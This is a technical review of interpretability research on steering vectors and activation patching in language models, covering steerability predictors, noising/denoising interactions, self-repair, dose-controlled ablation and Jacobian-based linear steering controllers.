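Accessibility predicts steering because part of any added vector reaches the unembedding directly through the residual stream. If the unembedding maps that vector to a high score for the target token, the token becomes more likely. Parity is an exception, because steering had almost no effect in Gemma despite an accessibility of 0.27. When Billa applied the unembedding to the parity vector, more than 13,000 other tokens scored higher than "odd". Billa names gender as another exception, with an effect of 0.012, but a table in the same paper lists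 its effect as 0.151, the third largest of all the concepts.

Steering did not always work at layers where a classifier could read the concept from the activations. On five other tasks in Gemma-2-2B, a trained classifier distinguished the target answer from other answers with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, but vectors added at early layers had no effect. Steering toward these answers worked only in the last few of the model's 26 layers.

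That limits what the result implies about propagation, because a vector added near the output passes through few further layers, and its direct path to the unembedding naturally explains most of its effect. The best layer for Tan and colleagues' datasets in Llama-2-7B-Chat was layer 13 of 32, so more than half of the network can still change the vector's effect. Linear accessibility is a good predictor for single-word answers, but it is less informative about behaviours that researchers steer from the middle of a model.

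### How the choice of vector matters

A sparse autoencoder learns thousands of features, each with a vector that could be used for steering. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tested whether the arrangement of these vectors predicts which ones steer easily. For each feature, they found the smallest steering strength on a fixed grid that raised the refusal rate on a set of 100 safety-related prompts by ten percentage points. They compared this strength with neighbour density, the average cosine between the feature's vector and its 50 nearest neighbours.

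Features in crowded regions generally needed less steering strength. Khan and colleagues suggest that steering along one feature also steers along its neighbours, which helps if the neighbours promote refusal too. Consistent with this, the neighbours of easily steered features in Gemma-2-9B were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction as those of hard-to-steer features.

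| Model | Layer (relative depth) | Correlation of density with required strength | Features that never reached the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 (77%) | −0.29 | 12% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 22 (85%) | −0.51 | 27% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 24 (92%) | −0.13, not significant | Unclear, as outputs became incoherent |
| Gemma-2-9B | 20 (48%) | −0.55 | 3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 36 (86%) | −0.33 | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 (47%) | −0.19 | 0% |
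| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 (72%) | −0.22 | 0% |

The signal is weak or absent at the deepest layers of both Gemma models, although in the 2B model it first grows stronger with depth. Part of the weakening may come from the experiment. At layer 24 of the 2B model, the same grid of strengths applied about 2.5 times as much force as at layer 22, and many outputs broke down. In Qwen3-8B, density did not predict the order of the features that responded. Even where the correlation was strongest, density predicted how features ranked but not the strength they needed.

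For vectors built from prompts, the choice of activations can matter more. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) changed only the activations used to build the vector. They steered three models toward 20 targets in four families: mentioning a given thing, adopting a style, refusing, and giving nonsensical answers. Vectors from the last token of a prompt requesting the behaviour succeeded in 47.6% of cases on average, compared with 19.8% for vectors averaged over the tokens of an answer that already shows the behaviour.

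Ye and colleagues conclude that the best activations come from the moment when the model is about to produce the behaviour. These activations also contain information unrelated to the target, such as the question itself. To remove it, the team ran the model on the same final question and opening words of the answer, but without the request, then subtracted the resulting activation. For vectors formed by averaging, this raised success from 60% with an ordinary contrast to 86% in Gemma-2-9B, from 35% to 55% in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 58% to 73% in Qwen2.5-7B.

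Braun and colleagues didn't find the same advantage. They took some vectors from activations just before the answer and others from the answer token itself, and neither kind was clearly better. They compared two logits at a fixed layer and strength, while Ye and colleagues judged free text and reported the best result over many layers and strengths. A success rate doesn't show whether a better vector reverses on fewer inputs or only has a larger average effect.

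### Why one strength cannot suit every behaviour

The best steering strength depends on the behaviour, and increasing the strength can affect different behaviours in quite different ways. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) steered Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B while it acted as an agent that could run code, search the web, handle files or ask the user for help. Yap built vectors for five traits by training linear classifiers on sparse-autoencoder features and converting their weights into directions in the residual stream. Yap then tested each combination of vector and strength on the same 50 tasks.

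| Vector | Strength 2 | Strength 3 | Shape of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Actions taken without asking rise from 0.30 to 2.10 per task | Similar gain, slightly less coherent | Rises, then collapses |
| Deference, added to the prompt only | Actions taken without asking rise by 0.80 standard deviations | No tool calls in 84% of tasks | Rises, then collapses |
| Tool use | No tool calls in 58% of tasks, against 38% without steering | 4.26 tool calls per task, against 1.34 without steering | Dips, then jumps |
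| Persistence | Fewer questions to the user, with no other action instead | Same | Suppression only |
| Risk calibration | Same | Same | Suppression only |

A strength of 2 works well for the autonomy and deference vectors but makes tool use worse than no steering, while a strength of 3 works well for tool use but ruins deference. The deference vector unexpectedly made the model act more independently. Yap found that all five vectors mainly changed the model's general tendency to act alone or ask the user.

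Scaling the push to the size of the activations wouldn't solve the problem. At strength 3, the tool-use push was 12.8 times the root-mean-square norm of the residual stream, and the model still made tool calls in 74% of tasks. The deference push was smaller, at 10.2 times that norm, but the model made no tool calls when Yap added it at every token. Neither the classifier's accuracy, the vector's length, nor the layer predicted the shape.

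The most useful comparison for propagation is between the tool-use and risk vectors. They came from the same layer, and their classifiers fitted almost equally well (R² of 0.792 and 0.795), but the vectors were nearly perpendicular. Only the tool-use vector produced new behaviour. Both vectors passed through the same later layers, so an average gain for those layers cannot explain the difference in behaviour.

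The curves include only a few steering strengths, so the jump in tool use could have a different shape between the tested points. Bas and Novak tested strengths from 1 to 20 and also found that, as strength increased, most traits became more pronounced and then faded, while the answers became steadily less coherent and relevant. Personality traits and misaligned behaviours peaked at low strengths, whereas some formatting habits benefited from stronger steering. Both studies averaged over prompts, so they don't show how much the best strength varies between inputs.

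When a steering vector is added can matter as much as its strength. Yap's autonomy vector had no effect when added only while the model was generating its response, which suggests that processing the prompt had already determined what the model would do. Ye and colleagues added their vectors only during generation and still changed the style and content of answers. The two studies used different models and tasks, and it is unclear which of these differences explains the contrasting results.

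### What the predictors measure

Only one of the measures in these studies describes propagation through the later layers. Billa pushed the residual stream in ten random directions, each time by 1% of its length, and divided the change in the logits by the length of the push. This ratio, the sensitivity, is a gain for random directions. Across the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B and five kinds of task, it had a rank correlation of −0.71 with the steering effect, so steering tended to work worse at more sensitive layers. Billa attributes this to unstable representations.

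Depth may explain the correlation just as well. The residual stream generally grows longer with depth, so adding a vector of fixed length has less effect in later layers. Sensitivity on the arithmetic task fell from 1,038 at layer 18 to 415 at layer 24, then jumped at the last layer. Steering worked only in late layers. These two trends would produce a negative correlation even if sensitivity had no influence on steering. Billa controlled for depth when testing linear accessibility, which reduced its correlation across layers to 0.51, but not when testing sensitivity.

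| Predictor | What it concerns | What it varies with |
|---|---|---|
| Letter or word of the target answer | Format of the question | Input |
| Agreement of training differences | Concept, at the layer of intervention | Concept and type of training prompt |
| Separation of the two classes | Concept, at the layer of intervention | Concept |
| Linear accessibility | Output layer | Concept and layer |
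| Crowding of sparse-autoencoder features | Vector | Feature and layer |
| Source of the activations | Vector | Method of construction |
| Sensitivity to random pushes | Propagation | Layer and concept, and in one analysis input |

Most of these predictors can help an experimenter choose a behaviour, a layer or a vector. Within a dataset, only the answer format has been shown to predict on which inputs the steering effect will reverse, and this predictor applies only to questions with labelled answers.

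### Does shared steerability count against propagation?

Tan and colleagues found that the same datasets tend to be steerable in different models. The ranking of datasets by steerability in Llama-2-7B-Chat correlated at 0.77 with the ranking in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, and at 0.59 when the test prompts contained added instructions. They conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. This seems to count against an explanation based on signal propagation, because two networks with different weights and numbers of layers should amplify and rotate perturbations differently.

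The argument works against the simplest version of the theory, because a single average gain can't rank 40 datasets in one model, let alone produce the same ranking in two. Response overlap, however, can vary between datasets because it depends on how similar the inputs are. A dataset of nearly identical questions should have higher overlap than a varied one in any network, so even random networks could share some differences between datasets. Tan and colleagues did not test whether question similarity predicts steerability.

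Another reply is that models trained on similar text may develop similar concepts and process them in similar ways. If so, their Jacobians would also act similarly on the directions that matter. Billa found some evidence of shared structure. Linear accessibility in Gemma-2-2B predicted steering effects in Llama-8B with a correlation of 0.88, almost as well as Llama's own accessibility did. But accessibility concerns the output layer, so this result doesn't show that the intermediate layers propagate perturbations similarly. Without Jacobians from both models, propagation remains a possible explanation, but this reply adds no evidence for it.

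The correlation of 0.77 is also for average effects, while reversals depend on the spread around the average. In the first-order formula, the average corresponds to ḡ·v and the variance to vᵀΣv. The variance of steerability within a dataset is most important for transfer, and the two models agree less on it, with a correlation of only 0.47. These comparisons between datasets also don't show whether the same questions reverse in both models.

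### Testing propagation input by input

A direct test would compute the Jacobian response to a steering vector at each input and compare it with the vector's measured effect on that input. None of the steering studies described here reports this comparison for either the full Jacobian response or its gain.

Billa comes closest, by analyzing prompts for which the model's top token was not the target. Billa grouped these failures by several properties, including sensitivity to random pushes on each prompt. Between 10% and 27% of the failures had high sensitivity and an activation far from the average, while about 10% had very low sensitivity. In the most common group, which made up 30% to 90% of failures depending on the task, the activations pointed against the steering vector from the start. Another 10% to 35% looked the same as successful prompts on every property.

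Failures therefore occurred at both high and low sensitivity, which is evidence against a simple rule that sensitive inputs steer badly. But Billa grouped only the failures, so the results don't show how often steering succeeds on equally sensitive prompts. Sensitivity to random pushes also has no sign, so at best it could predict the size of an effect, not whether the effect reverses.

One backward pass per input gives the signed quantity g(x)·v. It must match the measured effect at very small steering strengths, so a useful test would compare the two at the strengths people use. Comparing how accurately g(x)·v and the gain alone predict the effect would show how much of the variation comes from the direction of the response. On multiple-choice questions, the test would have to separate inputs by answer letter, because otherwise the change in the sign of w could be mistaken for a change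 in the Jacobian.

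## Why do activation patching results depend on the prompts?

The effect of a patch can vary between prompt pairs because the swapped activations differ, or because the later layers respond differently to the same change. Patching in both directions between two prompts isolates the response of the later layers, and the two directions often give different results.

### Noising and denoising

Activation patching uses two prompts, a clean prompt that produces the behaviour under study and a corrupted prompt that doesn't. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two ways to patch between them. Noising runs the model on the clean prompt and replaces a component's activation with its value from the corrupted prompt. If the behaviour breaks, the clean activation was necessary for it. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt and inserts the component's activation from the clean prompt. If the behaviour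 returns, the clean activation was enough to restore it.

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) uses a form of denoising to find attention heads that help a model infer a task from examples. The clean prompt pairs "Hot" with "Cold" and "Big" with "Small", then leaves "Clean" for the model to pair. The corrupted prompt pairs "House" with "Cold" and "Eagle" with "Small", so the examples no longer show a relation. The experimenters insert a head's average activation on clean prompts into the corrupted run and measure how much the probability of "Dirty" rises.

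Noising and denoising the same component can have different effects. For example, suppose a component outputs m, the rest of the network supplies b, and the final output is y = m·b, where m and b are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Noising m changes y from 1 to 0, an effect of 1. Denoising m leaves y at 0, because b is still 0. The difference between the two effects is the interaction effect, and here it equals the whole effect of noising.

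The product works like an AND gate, because y is 1 only if both factors are 1. An OR gate, y = m + b − m·b, gives the opposite result.

| Run | m | b | AND gate | OR gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, m noised | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted, m denoised | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of noising | | | 1 | 0 |
| Effect of denoising | | | 0 | 1 |
| Interaction effect | | | 1 | −1 |

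Heimersheim and Nanda note that real transformers can contain both AND and OR gates. A head that depends on an earlier head's output forms an AND gate with it, and two heads that can each do the same job form an OR gate. Noising one head at a time therefore tends to miss redundant heads, while denoising tends to miss heads that depend on others.

### The interaction effect as curvature

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derived the interaction effect for transformers in general. Let z be the residual stream on the corrupted prompt, just after the component has written to it, and let f(z) be the output measure. Moving to the clean prompt changes the component's output by δ_M. It also changes everything that bypasses the component, through the residual connection and the other heads of the layer, by δ_B. The four runs then give

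- f(z) for the corrupted run;
- f(z + δ_M) for the denoised run;
- f(z + δ_B) for the noised run;
- f(z + δ_M + δ_B) for the clean run.

The interaction effect is the effect of noising minus the effect of denoising:

INT = [f(z + δ_M + δ_B) − f(z + δ_B)] − [f(z + δ_M) − f(z)]

Each bracket is the effect of adding the same vector, δ_M, to a different stream, so INT directly measures how far a patch fails to transfer between two contexts. If INT is zero, the patch has the same effect in both.

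The effect of adding δ_M depends on the gradient of f, and moving the rest of the stream by δ_B changes that gradient by roughly Hδ_B, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Averaging H over the parallelogram whose corners are the four streams makes the result exact:

INT = δ_M · H̄ · δ_B

|INT| is at most |δ_M| × |δ_B| times the largest curvature of f in any direction on that parallelogram. If the later layers are affine there (a linear map plus a constant), all second derivatives are zero, so INT is zero no matter how far apart the prompts are. Otherwise, INT tends to grow with the distance between the prompts. With constant curvature, halving both δ_M and δ_B halves a first-order effect but quarters INT.

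Accurate first-order estimates don't rule out an interaction. In the product example, y is linear in m for any fixed b, so attribution patching gives the exact effect in both runs, even though the two effects differ.

The output measure can also create interactions. Suppose the logit difference between the right and wrong answers is −3 on the corrupted prompt, and the component and the rest of the network each add 2, with no interaction. If only these two answers are possible, the probability of the right answer is 5% in the corrupted run, 27% with either addition and 73% with both. Denoising therefore raises the probability by 22 percentage points, while noising lowers it by 46.

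### How often noising and denoising disagree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small by their average effect under noising and under denoising, then correlated the two rankings. One task was indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave milk to" with the name that appears only once. Another was Greater-Than, in which the model completes the end year of an event, which must be later than the start year.

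| Task | How the corrupted prompt differs | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI | The two names trade places | 0.919 |
| Greater-Than | The start year ends in 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI | Three different names, so none repeats | 0.509 |

In larger models, the correlation fell to 0.15 for IOI with three different names (GPT-2 medium) and 0.10 for Greater-Than (GPT-2 XL). These correlations include every head, and many heads barely affect the task, so random differences in their order may lower the correlation. But important heads change rank too. The next table shows five heads from the IOI experiment with three different names, which used 1,000 prompt pairs. Effects are in logits, ranks are out of 144, and L9H6 means head 6 of layer 9.

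| Head | Role | Effect of denoising (rank) | Effect of noising (rank) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Copies the right name to the output | 2.58 (1) | 0.29 (12) | −2.28 |
| L9H6 | Copies the right name to the output | 1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) | −1.56 |
| L8H6 | Keeps the copying heads off the repeated name | −0.02 (133) | 1.21 (1) | 1.24 |
| L5H5 | Helps to detect the repeated name | 0.02 (19) | 1.08 (2) | 1.06 |
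| L10H7 | Writes against the right name | −1.61 (144) | −1.25 (144) | 0.37 |

L5H5 behaves like part of an AND gate. Restoring it alone has almost no effect, because the rest of the model is still processing a prompt without a repeated name. The apparent effect of L9H6 changes sign, since restoring it in the corrupted run favours the right name, but so does removing it from the clean run.

Effects also vary between prompt pairs of the same kind. For 22 of the 26 heads in the known IOI circuit, the standard deviation of the denoising effect exceeded the size of its mean. The noising effect of L9H9 has a mean of 0.29 and, judging from its confidence interval, a standard deviation of about 0.60. If the effects follow a normal distribution, noising this head improves the answer on about 31% of pairs, compared with 2% for L5H5.

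Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the high correlations to the closeness of the prompts. As evidence, they gradually moved the patched activations of six heads from their clean to their corrupted values and found that the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

The comparison between tasks may also reflect how the prompts are paired. When the two names are swapped, the right answer to one prompt is the wrong answer to the other. Noising with the first prompt as clean is then the same run as denoising with the second as clean, and switching the roles reverses the sign of INT. If each prompt is used equally often in both roles, the interactions cancel in the average, even if they are large for individual pairs. The same argument applies to singular and plural subjects. The correlations of 0.919 and 0.996 may therefore overstate how well a patch transfers within a single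 pair.

Toy transformers have far fewer interactions. Tracr compiles short programs into transformer weights, and researchers use the resulting models to test circuit-finding methods because they know which components matter. In 99 of 129 such models, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction for any component or input. Tracr stores each variable in its own set of directions, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so the contributions usually just add. Testing a patching method on these models therefore doesn't show how well it handles the interactions that occur in trained ones.

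### Self-repair

Researchers often remove a component's contribution by overwriting its output with zeros (zero ablation), an average (mean ablation) or its value on another prompt (resample ablation). Noising is a form of resample ablation. These ablations often do less damage than the component's role would suggest.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared two measures of a layer's effect in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model. The first is the direct effect, which is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the most likely token. The second is the change in that logit after resample ablation of the layer. On 1,209 factual prompts, ablating an attention layer usually lowered the logit by less than the direct effect. In some cases a later attention layer contributed more, and later MLPs that normally reduce the top token's logit reduced it less. In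 the middle layers, these changes offset about 70% of the loss.

The compensation there was fairly regular, with a linear fit to the direct effect explaining 92% of the variance at layer 23. McGrath and colleagues also ruled out the idea that models learn to compensate because dropout silences components during training, since this model had trained without dropout.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found much less regularity when ablating single heads on ordinary text. The paper defines self-repair as the change in the right token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution,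 so ablating the head raised the right token's logit.

When a head's output is removed, the final normalization can offset part of the loss even if no later component responds. Removing the output often shortens the residual stream, and normalization then scales up what remains. Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and normalization scales up the rest by 2%. The logit falls to 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a loss of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

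Individual neurons in later MLPs also contribute to self-repair, but which neurons contribute varies by prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens tested.

But self-repair doesn't always involve an interaction. Suppose an early head outputs c, a later head outputs r = s − 0.7c, where s comes from elsewhere in the network, and the model's output is c + r. On the clean prompt c = 1 and s = 0.8, and on the corrupted prompt both are 0. Noising the early head lowers the output from 1.1 to 0.8, and denoising it raises the output from 0 to 0.3. The later head cancels 70% of the early head's contribution, but the effect is 0.3 in both directions and INT is zero. This kind of self-repair doesn't prevent a patch from transferring between the two prompts.

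The later head can also look like a backup that switches on. Noising it lowers the output by 0.1 in the intact model but by 0.8 once the early head has lost its signal, even though the model in this example is fully linear. Vaidyanathan and colleagues observed a similar rise in GPT-2's L10H2, from 0.05 to 0.31 after they ablated three name-copying heads.

### Ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that apparent self-repair usually works like the linear example. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the asserted fact. In every model, one or two MLP neurons, which the paper calls the core, carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict.

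They then set the core's activation to different points on the line through its values on the two statements. If those values are a and a′, overwriting a with v gives a dose of

λ = (2v − a − a′) / (a − a′)

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the statements, and −1 substitutes the partner's value. The usual ablations also correspond to doses, but ones that the experimenter doesn't choose. This table uses invented activations to show how much the dose can vary.

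| Activation on the statement and its partner | Dose from swapping | Dose from zero ablation | Dose from mean ablation (mean of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 and 2.5 | −1 | −11 | −3 |
| 1 and −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

Zero ablation can remove the signal on one prompt pair, but on another it can flip the signal's sign and make it many times larger. Mean ablation can strengthen the signal.

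Next, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much 81 later neurons and other directions contributed to the right verdict at each dose. They fitted a straight line to each contribution:

contribution = own + γλ

The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of them. It was negative in 52 cases, meaning that the contribution rose as the core lost its signal. One such neuron in Qwen2.5-7B lowers the margin for the right verdict by about 2.9 logits in the intact model and by about 0.6 after a full swap. An ablation study could count this 2.3-logit difference as repair, although the neuron lowers the margin in both conditions.

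Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at ½ and −½, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 across models. This is good evidence that compensation grows with the amount of signal removed, with no threshold at which backups switch on. The relationship is only approximately linear, since a quadratic curve predicted the same points better and the response levelled off beyond a dose of −1.

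The effect of normalization also seems to depend on the type of ablation. Ahmad and colleagues estimate that normalization explains at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. A swap inserts an activation that the model produces naturally, so it doesn't necessarily reduce the norm of the residual stream, whereas zero ablation often does.

The same method gave similar results on IOI in GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten later heads that the intervention could affect followed the law, and all seven had negative slopes. As in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' experiments, L10H2 and L11H2 contributed more when name-copying heads lost their signal, while L10H1 hardly changed. Uncontrolled doses may therefore explain some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda found between tokens. How much they explain is unknown, because the dose experiments cover one true-or-false task and one GPT-2 circuit, while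 Rushing and Nanda used ordinary text.

### Why criticality does not limit interactions

The growth factor χ describes how much a network stretches a small perturbation on average. Interactions are a second-order property, because they depend on how the response to one change varies with the rest of the stream. A network on the critical line can therefore preserve the length of perturbations and still have large interactions.

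The response overlap ρ gives a rough estimate of the size of these interactions in a random network. For a small change and a random linear readout, the effects on two inputs have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, so the typical difference between them, which is the interaction, is √(2(1 − ρ)) times the typical effect. In the earlier critical ReLU network, the overlap was 0.27 after four layers and 0.08 after ten, so the typical interaction is about 1.2 times the typical effect after four layers and 1.4 times after ten. For the random 32-block transformer, with an overlap of 0.86, it is about half the typical effect. These estimates assume a change unrelated to the weights and activations, whereas a real patch comes from the model's own activations.

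Mean-field theory can also describe curvature directly. Poole and colleagues followed a curve of inputs through a random network and found that its squared curvature changes from layer to layer as

new = 3χ₂/χ² + old/χ, with χ₂ = σ_w² E[φ″(z)²]

At χ = 1, each layer adds 3χ₂, and curvature from earlier layers doesn't fade. In a critical tanh network with κ = 0.1 in Caesar's expansion, a circle of inputs becomes about 5.6 times as curved over 50 layers, while its length stays the same on average.

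These calculations give only the typical size of the interactions. With a random readout, interactions are positive as often as negative, but in GPT-2 their sign differs systematically between heads with different roles. Predicting which heads will give different results on different prompts therefore requires the trained weights.

### Choosing prompts

Close prompt pairs keep interactions small, and Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes when exploring what each component tracks. But a narrow change can hide important components. Swapping the two names in an IOI prompt leaves a repeated name in both prompts, so patching gives little weight to the heads that detect repetition. With this swap, noising ranks none of the four heads in one such group among the top 26. One of them, L5H5, ranks second when the corrupted prompt has three different names. Results from close pairs are more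 likely to carry over to prompts that differ in the same way, but they can't reveal everything the model needs for the task.

To confirm a proposed circuit, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend a broad set of prompts that varies every feature the circuit is supposed to use. The experimenter noises all components outside the circuit together and checks whether the behaviour survives. They must be tested together because their individual effects don't add up to their joint effect. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues lowered the logit difference by 4.75 when they ablated the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, but by only 3.68 when they ablated all 144 heads. The heads outside the circuit raised the logit difference while the circuit was intact but lowered it once the circuit was ablated.

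Running both noising and denoising on every pair shows whether a result depends on the rest of the prompt. A small interaction on each pair is better evidence of transfer than a small average across pairs, because positive and negative interactions can cancel. The pairs should include names and sentence patterns that weren't used to find the component, since a patch that transfers between two prompts may still fail on a third.

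Matched prompts also make the size of the intervention easier to control. Swapping in the partner prompt's activation gives every pair a dose of −1, while zero ablation can push activations far outside their natural range. Rushing and Nanda likewise recommend either avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalization factor fixed during the experiment. Measuring the logit difference avoids the curvature added by converting logits to probabilities.

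## Can a linear model of the layers predict and control an intervention's effect?

Random-network theory predicts an average gain from a few statistics of the weights. The alternative is to measure the trained layers directly. An experimenter computes each layer's Jacobian Aₖ at activations the model actually produces, and treats the network as a chain of linear steps:

δₖ₊₁ ≈ Aₖ(δₖ + uₖ)

Here δₖ is the change that reaches layer k and uₖ is the vector added there. For small changes on a single input, the formula is the chain rule. It is useful for transfer only if Jacobians measured on some inputs also describe others, and the formula still holds for interventions large enough to change behaviour.

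### A surrogate with 32 dimensions

*As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (Nettasinghe and Joseph, 2026) replaces the 1,280 × 1,280 Jacobian of a GPT-2-large layer with a 32 × 32 matrix. The paper tracks only the last token of the prompt and freezes the activations of all the others. Freezing them introduces no error when the push is at the last token, because earlier tokens in GPT-2 can't attend to later ones.

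The first of the 32 axes at each layer is a concept direction, the normalized difference between the mean activations of two classes of text, such as toxic and harmless comments. The other 31 follow how the average Jacobians of the later layers transform a push along this direction. Random axes gave worse predictions.

A layer's gain is how far the final activation moves along the concept direction per unit of push at that layer. Multiplying the small matrices from layer k upward gives the predicted gain for layer k. To measure the true gain, Nettasinghe and Joseph added and subtracted 0.1 times the concept direction in the full model. They then compared the predicted and measured gains across layers on ten classification datasets.

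| Model | Mean rank correlation | Mean linear correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2-medium | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2-large | 0.995 | 0.997 |

Each dataset supplied separate sets of prompts for the concept directions, the Jacobians and the measured gains, so the surrogate was tested on prompts it had not been fitted to. All three sets came from the same task and used the same template, so the result shows only that the surrogate carries over to new prompts of the same kind.

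However, it carries over only as an average. Nettasinghe and Joseph averaged the predicted gains over one set of prompts and the measured gains over another, then correlated the two curves. Suppose the gains at three layers are 3, 6 and 9 on half of the prompts and −1, −2 and −3 on the other half. The average gains are 1, 2 and 3. A surrogate that predicts these averages exactly has a correlation of 1 and correctly identifies the third layer as the best, even though the vector has the opposite of its intended effect on half of the prompts at every layer, most strongly at the third. The surrogate predicts a gain for each prompt before averaging, so it would be easy to compare predicted and measured gains prompt by prompt, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

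The pushes were also tiny. The main results used a length of 0.1, and the robustness checks went up to 0.5, whereas a typical activation near the input of GPT-2 small has a length of about 56. If activations in GPT-2-large are similar, a steering vector as long as the activation would be several hundred times longer than the pushes in the main test. The experiment therefore shows that a few directions carry most of a small push's effect on the concept score, but not that a linear model holds at practical strengths. The trend with model size comes from three models in one family, and it did not appear in every dataset.

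The surrogate is more convincing as a tool for dividing a push among layers. Let h be the list of predicted gains and Δ the desired shift. The pushes with the smallest total squared length, or energy, are

u = Δh / |h|²

so each layer gets a share in proportion to its gain. With gains of 3 and 1 and a desired shift of 1, the pushes are 0.3 and 0.1, with an energy of 0.1. Equal pushes would need an energy of 0.125, and a push at the second layer alone would need 1. In GPT-2-large, equal pushes at all layers typically took two to five times the energy of the surrogate's schedule, and pushing only at the last layer often took ten times as much. These schedules worked in the full model, though the target shifts were again small, between 0.05 and 0.2.

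### Do different inputs share a layer's Jacobian?

Recomputing every Jacobian for every prompt takes a lot of compute, so a practical controller has to reuse them. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) tests whether reuse is reasonable by computing the Jacobian at 50 activations at each layer of Gemma-2-2B and comparing every pair.

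The comparison starts from the singular value decomposition of each Jacobian, J = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are input directions, the columns of U are the output directions they map to, and Σ contains the singular values. The similarity score measures how much the strongest output directions of two Jacobians overlap, weighted by their singular values. It is 1 when both the output directions and their relative strengths match.

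For unrelated inputs, the similarity reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers but was lower in the intermediate ones. For prompts about a single concept, such as clouds, it was more even across layers, at around 0.5 in the intermediate ones. Skifstad and colleagues found the same general pattern in Qwen-2.5-3B and two Llama models. They also mixed program code with Japanese text and with adversarial prompts. There was some similarity between different kinds of text, but less than within each kind.

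So the agreement is weakest in the layers where researchers most often steer. The score also leaves out V, so it doesn't compare the input directions that produce the shared outputs. Suppose the Jacobian is pqᵀ on input A and −pqᵀ on input B, where p and q are unit vectors. The output directions and strengths match, so the similarity is 1, but a push along q produces p on A and −p on B. If the Jacobian on B were prᵀ, with r a unit vector perpendicular to q, the similarity would still be 1, but the push would have no effect on B.

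Leaving input directions out of the similarity measure probably matters more in early layers than in late ones. Fernando and Guitchounts found that in Gemma 4 E4B, the strongest input and output directions largely coincide in the late layers but are almost unrelated in the early ones. If Gemma-2-2B behaves the same way, a similarity of 0.8 in a late layer suggests that inputs share input directions too, but the same value in an early layer provides little evidence about them. Response overlap avoids this problem because it compares J(A)v with J(B)v directly, including the sign.

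*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) uses "locally linear" in a different sense. Golden freezes a model's nonlinear parts at their values for one input, and the resulting linear map reproduces the output on that input to within about one part in a million. But the map fails for nearby inputs, and Golden recomputes it for every sequence. The SiLU function, x·sigmoid(x), shows why the map fails. At x = 2 the sigmoid is 0.88, and freezing it gives the correct output, 1.76. Under the frozen map, the output changes by 0.88 per unit change in x, but the true slope is 1.09 because the sigmoid also changes with x. A frozen map can therefore reproduce an output exactly and still underestimate the effect of an intervention.

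### Steering with feedback

Skifstad and colleagues used their measured Jacobians to build a controller. At each layer, it takes the usual difference of means, with length μₖ and unit direction vₖ, and sets a target position λμₖ along that direction. The user chooses λ. If zₖ is the last token's activation, the controller adds

uₖ = (λμₖ − vₖ·zₖ) Kₖvₖ

The term in brackets is the target minus the current activation. With a target of 5, an activation at 2 receives 3Kₖvₖ, one at 5 receives nothing, and one at 7 receives −2Kₖvₖ. A fixed steering vector would add the same vector to all three.

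The matrix Kₖ contains the model of propagation. It comes from the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard method in control engineering that minimizes a weighted sum of squared deviations from the target and squared pushes. The calculation runs backward from the last layer, so each push accounts for how the later layers will change it. Skifstad and colleagues compute the Jacobians once, at the average activations of the desirable prompts. They then keep every Kₖ fixed and measure only the distance to the target for each token.

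The controller corrects for differences in where activations start. It also corrects for losses between layers: if a layer cancels half of a push, the remaining distance to the target is larger at the next layer, so the controller pushes harder there. But it measures position along vₖ, not behaviour. On a reversed input, where moving along v makes the behaviour worse, the controller would therefore worsen it more reliably.

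Skifstad and colleagues also derived a limit on how far the controlled activation can stray from a reference path:

|δₖ| ≤ ‖Φₖ,₁‖ |δ₁| + Σᵢ ‖Φₖ,ᵢ₊₁‖ (|εᵢ| + ½Lᵢ|δᵢ|²)

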